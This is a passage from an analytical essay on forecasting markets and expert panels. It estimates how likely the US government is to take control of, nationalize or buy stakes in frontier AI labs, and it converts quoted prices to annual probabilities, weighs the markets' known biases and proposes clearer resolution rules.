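| Control of Anthropic before 2030 | Manifold | 22% | Undated |
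| Functional seizure of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Manifold | 14% | 19 April 2026 |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier lab by 2030 (Young) | Manifold | 47% | 13 September 2025 |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier lab by 2030 (Young) | Manifold | 78% | 13 September 2025 |
| Nationalization of a top US lab by 2030 | Manifold | 42% | 23 February 2025 |
| Stake in OpenAI before 2027 | Probably Kalshi | 64–68% | Early June 2026 |
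| Stake in OpenAI by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | 16% | 14 July 2026 |
| Stake in Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | 20% | 14 July 2026 |
| At least 1% of both companies before 20 January 2029 | Kalshi | 56% | August 2026 |
| $10 billion AI project in the US or China by 2030 (Carlini) | Manifold | 77% | 19 April 2026 |
| "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 | Manifold | 35% | 31 January 2025 |
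| First AGI comes from a government project | Metaculus | 11% | October 2026 |
| Launch of a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI | Metaculus | February 2028 (median) | 26 October 2026 |

Some of these prices are out of date simply because time has passed. If Polymarket's 16% for OpenAI was right in July and nothing changed the daily chance of a deal, the fair price on 1 December was about 3%. Kalshi's price should have been somewhat higher, because an announcement would be enough to resolve its market to Yes.

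The control contract has three more years to run, so the same adjustment is much smaller, lowering the price from 40% in June to about 36% on 1 December. A price above 36% would suggest that traders saw the second half of 2026 as a step toward government control, while a lower price would suggest that the voluntary accord had reassured them.

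## Putting the odds on one scale

On 14 July 2026, Polymarket traders gave a government stake in OpenAI a 16% chance. Five weeks earlier, Kalshi traders had given government control of any AI company or project a 40% chance. The stake had lower odds even though it is the milder event. The deadlines explain much of this, because Polymarket's contract had five and a half months left and Kalshi's had about three and a half years.

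### The chance per year

Prices with different deadlines are easier to compare as a chance per year. Suppose an event has the same chance *q* in every year until it happens, which is called a constant hazard rate. The chance that it does not happen for *T* years is then (1 − q)^T. If the quoted probability is *p*, that same chance is 1 − p. Setting the two equal and solving for *q* gives:

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

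Octagon AI's copy of the Kalshi control contract shows 40% with 3.57 years left. Raising 0.60 to the power of 1/3.57 gives 0.867, so the chance is about 13% a year.

The table below applies the formula to the main questions. Two of the table's estimates come from larger groups than most of these markets attract. Metaculus's *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) had 82 forecasters in November 2025. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated in May and June 2026 when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

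| Event | Source | Date | Probability | Years left | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi | 7 June 2026 | 40% | 3.6 | 13.3% |
| Control of any AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus | 18 November 2025 | 20% | 3.1 | 6.9% |
| Functional seizure of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 14% | 1.7 | 8.5% |
| Control of OpenAI before 2030 | Manifold | 1 February 2026 | 21% | 3.9 | 5.8% |
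| Nationalization of a top US lab by the end of 2030 | Manifold | 23 February 2025 | 42% | 5.9 | 8.9% |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier lab by 2030 (Young) | Manifold | 13 September 2025 | 47% | 4.3 | 13.7% |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier lab by 2030 (Young) | Manifold | 13 September 2025 | 78% | 4.3 | 29.7% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029 | Manifold | 31 January 2025 | 35% | 3.9 | 10.4% |
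| $10 billion AI project in the US or China by 2030 (Carlini) | Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 77% | 4.7 | 26.8% |
| Launch of a Manhattan/Apollo project, any country | Metaculus | 26 October 2026 | 50% (median date) | 1.3 | 41% |
| Stake in OpenAI by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | 14 July 2026 | 16% | 0.5 | 31.2% |
| At least 1% of both OpenAI and Anthropic before 20 January 2029 | Kalshi | August 2026 | 56% | 2.4 | about 29% |
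| US, UK or EU restricts an AI release by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | 50% | 4.6 | about 14% |

Traders thought a stake in OpenAI was more than twice as likely per year as control of any AI company, as one would expect. Converting to annual odds also makes the excitement of early June look stranger, since a 64% chance of a stake within seven months works out to 84% a year.

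The odds of control or a full takeover range from about 6% to 14% a year. Among similar questions, Metaculus and Kalshi differ most. At Metaculus' 6.9% a year, the chance over the 3.57 years left on Kalshi's contract would be about 23%, compared with Kalshi's 40%.

The 41% for a Manhattan-style launch comes from the date Metaculus displays, which reflects many neglected forecasts. Using the corrected median of spring 2031 lowers the figure to about 14% a year.

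A constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance each year, is a convention for comparing forecasts, which may themselves imply a rate that changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 25% chance of a restricted release by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If each date means the end of the year, the chance per year is about 11% until the end of 2028, 18% for the next two years and 16% after that. If each date means the start of the year, it stays between 16% and 18%.

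The rate for government control could be much less steady. Anyone who expects officials to act only once AI can do most research should put a low chance on 2026 and a high chance on the year when AI seems close to doing so. That person can infer little about 2029 from a question ending in 2027. The end of Trump's term in January 2029 could also abruptly raise or lower the rate.

### An unchanged price can be news

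If the annual chance of an event stays constant, its market price should fall as the deadline approaches. On 17 January 2025, Manifold showed a 42% chance that the government would nationalize a top US lab by 2030. That market runs to the end of 2030, so the price implied an 8.7% chance each year. If traders' estimate of the annual chance had not changed, the price should have fallen to about 34% by mid-June 2026, or about 32% if the deadline were the start of 2030. A price still at 42% would have implied an 11.3% chance each year, an increase of nearly a third.

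This reasoning works only if people are actively trading. The price in Young's market on hard nationalization of any frontier lab rose from 45% in January 2025 to 47% in September, although the passage of time alone should have lowered it to about 40%. Taken literally, these prices imply that traders raised their estimate of the yearly probability from 11.3% to 13.7%. With so few bets, more likely almost nobody had adjusted the price for the shorter time remaining.

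Kalshi's control contract rose from 37% in March 2026 to 40% in June, although it should have drifted down to about 35%. That is slightly better evidence of growing concern because traders had real money at stake, but it is still weak because the price had moved nine points and back within two days in April.

### What it costs to wait

Traders who buy a contract that ends in 2030 tie up their money until then, unless they sell it first. If savings earn 4% a year and the contract has 3.6 years to run, a dollar in savings would grow to $1.15, so the contract has to return at least 15% on average to be worth buying.

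Take a trader who believes the event has a 20% chance:

- A "yes" contract is worth 20 cents on average at the deadline. It beats savings only if it costs less than 20 ÷ 1.15, or about 17.4 cents.
- A "no" contract is worth 80 cents on average. It beats savings only if it costs less than 80 ÷ 1.15, or about 69.5 cents, which means that "yes" has to cost more than 30.5 cents.

This trader, who thinks the event has a 20% chance, gains nothing by betting at any price between 17.4 and 30.5 cents. The range is 13 points wide whatever the trader believes, but here it extends less than 3 points below the trader's estimate and more than 10 points above it. The price of an unlikely event can therefore stay too high for years even if every trader knows it is too high.

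*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes earlier research on bias toward 50% in long-horizon markets. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, a now-closed exchange, and found that prices were well calibrated near the deadline but biased toward 50% by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points further from it. A theoretical model by Antweiler implies a bias of about 6 points.

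Both exchanges now pay interest on some open bets. Kalshi began paying 4.05% on cash and positions on 10 October 2024. By 13 November 2026 the rate was 3.50%, according to Kalshi's help page. If savings earn 4% and the price stays near what the trader paid, the range in the example shrinks from 13 points to 2, and runs from about 19.6 cents to 21.6 cents.

Kalshi pays this interest only to users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250, which is more than buyers of "yes" had spent in total on the control contract by June. Even with the interest, a trader who expects to earn 8% a year by buying shares instead would stay out at prices between about 17 and 33 cents, a slightly wider range than the original.

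Polymarket has been more selective. In March 2026 it paid 4% a year on 13 listed events, all of them about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine. Its contracts on government stakes in AI companies were not on the list, but this made little difference because they had less than a year to run.

Few long contracts have both opened and ended since interest payments began, so it is too early to measure the effect of interest in real markets. Maresca instead simulated markets with large language models as traders, comparing four-day and two-year contracts with and without interest. Maresca set the true probability and so could measure errors directly.

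The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 points, far less than earlier research suggested. Interest removed about 83% of the accuracy loss and raised the share of wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%. However, the simulated traders were language models, which may be more patient and consistent than humans. They also had the same information in longer and shorter markets, whereas real traders in 2026 know much less about 2029 than about next week.

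The cost of waiting is probably not the main problem for the control contract. A trader who accepted Metaculus' yearly rate would have valued "no" at about 77 cents in June, when it cost 62. The expected gain was about 25% before fees, or 6% a year, plus any interest. That return should have been attractive, but a hundred contracts would have earned only about $15 on average by 2030, and few people would study the contract's rules for so little money.

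### How accurate the platforms have been

Prediction markets have done best on heavily traded election questions. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecast of the national presidential race was more accurate than every poll-based model. Kalshi also beat all the poll-based models in the state and Senate races.

The paper found an exception in Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, and their accuracy suffered. Polls also did better on control of the House, where a trader who bet on the polling site FiveThirtyEight's forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have earned 32 cents per dollar staked.

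More money does not always mean better forecasts, though. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election cycle. By their measure, 78% of Kalshi's markets and 67% of Polymarket's predicted the outcome better than chance. PredictIt, a smaller exchange that limited how much each trader could stake, did better than either. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports that Polymarket was slightly more accurate than Kalshi in the state presidential races it covers, so Polymarket's lower score in Clinton and Huang's study may partly reflect a different mix of questions.

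Distance from the deadline matters more for forecasts of nationalization. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket through 2025 to check whether events priced at, say, 40% happened 40% of the time. Political prices on both exchanges were too close to 50%, so contracts on likely events were priced too low and those on unlikely events too high.

Le summarizes the error as a slope, which equals 1 when prices match outcomes and exceeds 1 when they are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month left, the slope was 1.73. Ignoring any general bias toward "yes" or "no", the corrected probability for a price *p* and a slope *b* is:

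p^b ÷ (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

A slope of 1.73 lowers Kalshi's 40% for government control to 33%, or from 13% a year to about 11%. The correction is much larger for low prices. It lowers the 15% that Kalshi traders gave to a stake in OpenAI in April 2026 to about 5%.

These corrected figures are only a rough guide. Le groups together all contracts with more than a month left, whether they have six weeks or three years to run. Many of the political contracts were about elections. For contracts about the Trump administration, which are closer in subject to a takeover, the slope ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left. Those slopes would correct a price of 40% to anywhere from 34% to 45%, so even the direction of the correction is uncertain.

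The evidence on very unlikely events is mixed:

- On Kalshi, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, according to Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*. They studied 46,282 contracts up to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before closing.
- On Polymarket, similar purchases lost 19% of the money spent, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found from 588 million trades. But the margin of error includes zero. The average loss was 6% when each contract counted equally, and there was a gain of 4% when related contracts counted as one event.

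Bets on unlikely outcomes in Polymarket's political markets lost money on average, whether measured by money spent or by contract. So a price of 5 cents for a government takeover would probably be too high on either exchange, though it is hard to say by how much.

Most of this evidence does not cover the control contract. Bürgi and colleagues left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, and the control contract had at most $419 in June. Accuracy studies also need contracts that have ended, and few multi-year contracts have ended on either exchange.

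Results from real-money exchanges don't automatically apply to Metaculus or Manifold. Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so having it tied up until a question resolves can't bias their forecasts, but nobody can profit by correcting a neglected forecast either. That bias is possible on Manifold, because mana (its play money) tied up in a bet until 2030 can't be used to win more on questions that end next week. Manifold claims an average error of 4 points across its markets as a whole, which is little evidence of how accurate a market with four traders is.

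### What panels of forecasters estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a useful check on Kalshi because it forecast a milder event. The panel gave a 50% chance that any of three governments would restrict a single model's release by 2030, which comes to about 14% a year. Kalshi's price came to 13% a year for the US government taking operational control of a company or project. The two chances should not be nearly equal, because keeping one model off the market is a much smaller step than running the company that made it.

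The panel may have been too cautious. On 12 June, shortly after the panel's survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This did not count as restricting a release, because both models were already out, but it suggests that officials were more willing to intervene than many forecasters had assumed. Even so, the panel would have to be very far off for Kalshi's price to look right, and the small amount of money behind that price is itself a strong reason to distrust it.

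The workshop for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* dealt more directly with government control. Its 34% forecast for a government-led project can't be converted to a yearly probability, because it is conditional on someone in the United States building AI by 2035 that greatly speeds up AI research. The participants were also very uncertain, and their 90% intervals ran from 11% to 61% on average.

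Nationalization and legal compulsion made up only 7 points of that 34%. Adding contractors and consortia brings the total to 30%, still below Kalshi's 40% even though the workshop's period is five years longer. Both figures could be right, because Kalshi's contract also covers companies that never build such a system. But the gap is another reason to think 40% is too high.

The workshop had few earlier numerical forecasts to compare with its own, and according to its report, none had used structured methods or people with expertise specific to the US government. The workshop's method, in which participants discuss and revise their estimates without having to agree, is too new to have a long-run record. Superforecasters have outperformed subject experts on questions about the next year or so, but evidence over longer periods is limited.

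### What a good question has to settle

All these numbers would be easier to use if the questions were more specific, starting with who has to act. "The US government" could mean the president, Congress, any federal agency or a court that appoints a receiver, so the rules should list which ones count. They should also name the companies and cover their successors. A question about several governments, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, gives only an upper limit on the probability for the United States.

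The rules also need to specify which legal means count. A question limited to the Defense Production Act would exclude the June directive, which was based on export controls. If any means counts, the rules must also state whether that includes a contract the company signed voluntarily, or private pressure that executives chose not to resist.

The amount of control is the hardest part to define. The best model available is the workshop's two-part test, under which the government must both control when training starts and stops and acquire the final model. Someone could check both conditions against a contract or an order. The workshop's report tests the definition on two invented cases:

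- The White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can stop it, but never does, and the company keeps the model. This fails because the government doesn't acquire the model.
- A company trains a model without government involvement, but the law requires it to hand over a copy. This fails because the government didn't control the training.

If both arrangements applied to the same model, the project could qualify. Kalshi's phrase "operational control" gives a trader no comparable way to decide.

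A minimum duration would prevent disputes over brief takeovers. Manifold's rules on Anthropic don't specify whether a takeover that a judge stopped within a week would count. Requiring control to last 90 consecutive days would exclude most takeovers that a court quickly blocks. The rules would still have to specify how to treat a 90-day period that begins before the deadline and ends after it.

Question writers should also decide in advance what evidence will count. Steptoe advises exchanges to name their sources before trading begins, test the wording on borderline cases and limit their own discretion over the result. For a question about control, the best sources are the text of an order or contract, company filings and court records. Newspaper reports are a reasonable fallback, but the rules should accept them only if they describe particular powers and don't just use the word "nationalization".

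A question about a secret project needs two dates, one for the event and one for the evidence. For example, it could ask whether the government took control before 2030 and accept documents published up to 2035. On a real-money market, if savings earn 4% and the exchange pays no interest, the extra five years would widen the range of prices at which a trader gains nothing by betting from 13 points to 29. The interest Kalshi currently pays would reduce that range to about 5 points.

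Metaculus is a better place for such a question because nobody's money would be locked up. It could also list a second version that counts only what the public knows by the start of 2030. If forecasters gave 10% to that version and 18% to the one that accepts later documents, the 8-point difference would be their estimate of the chance that the government takes control, keeps it secret past the deadline, and is found out by 2035.
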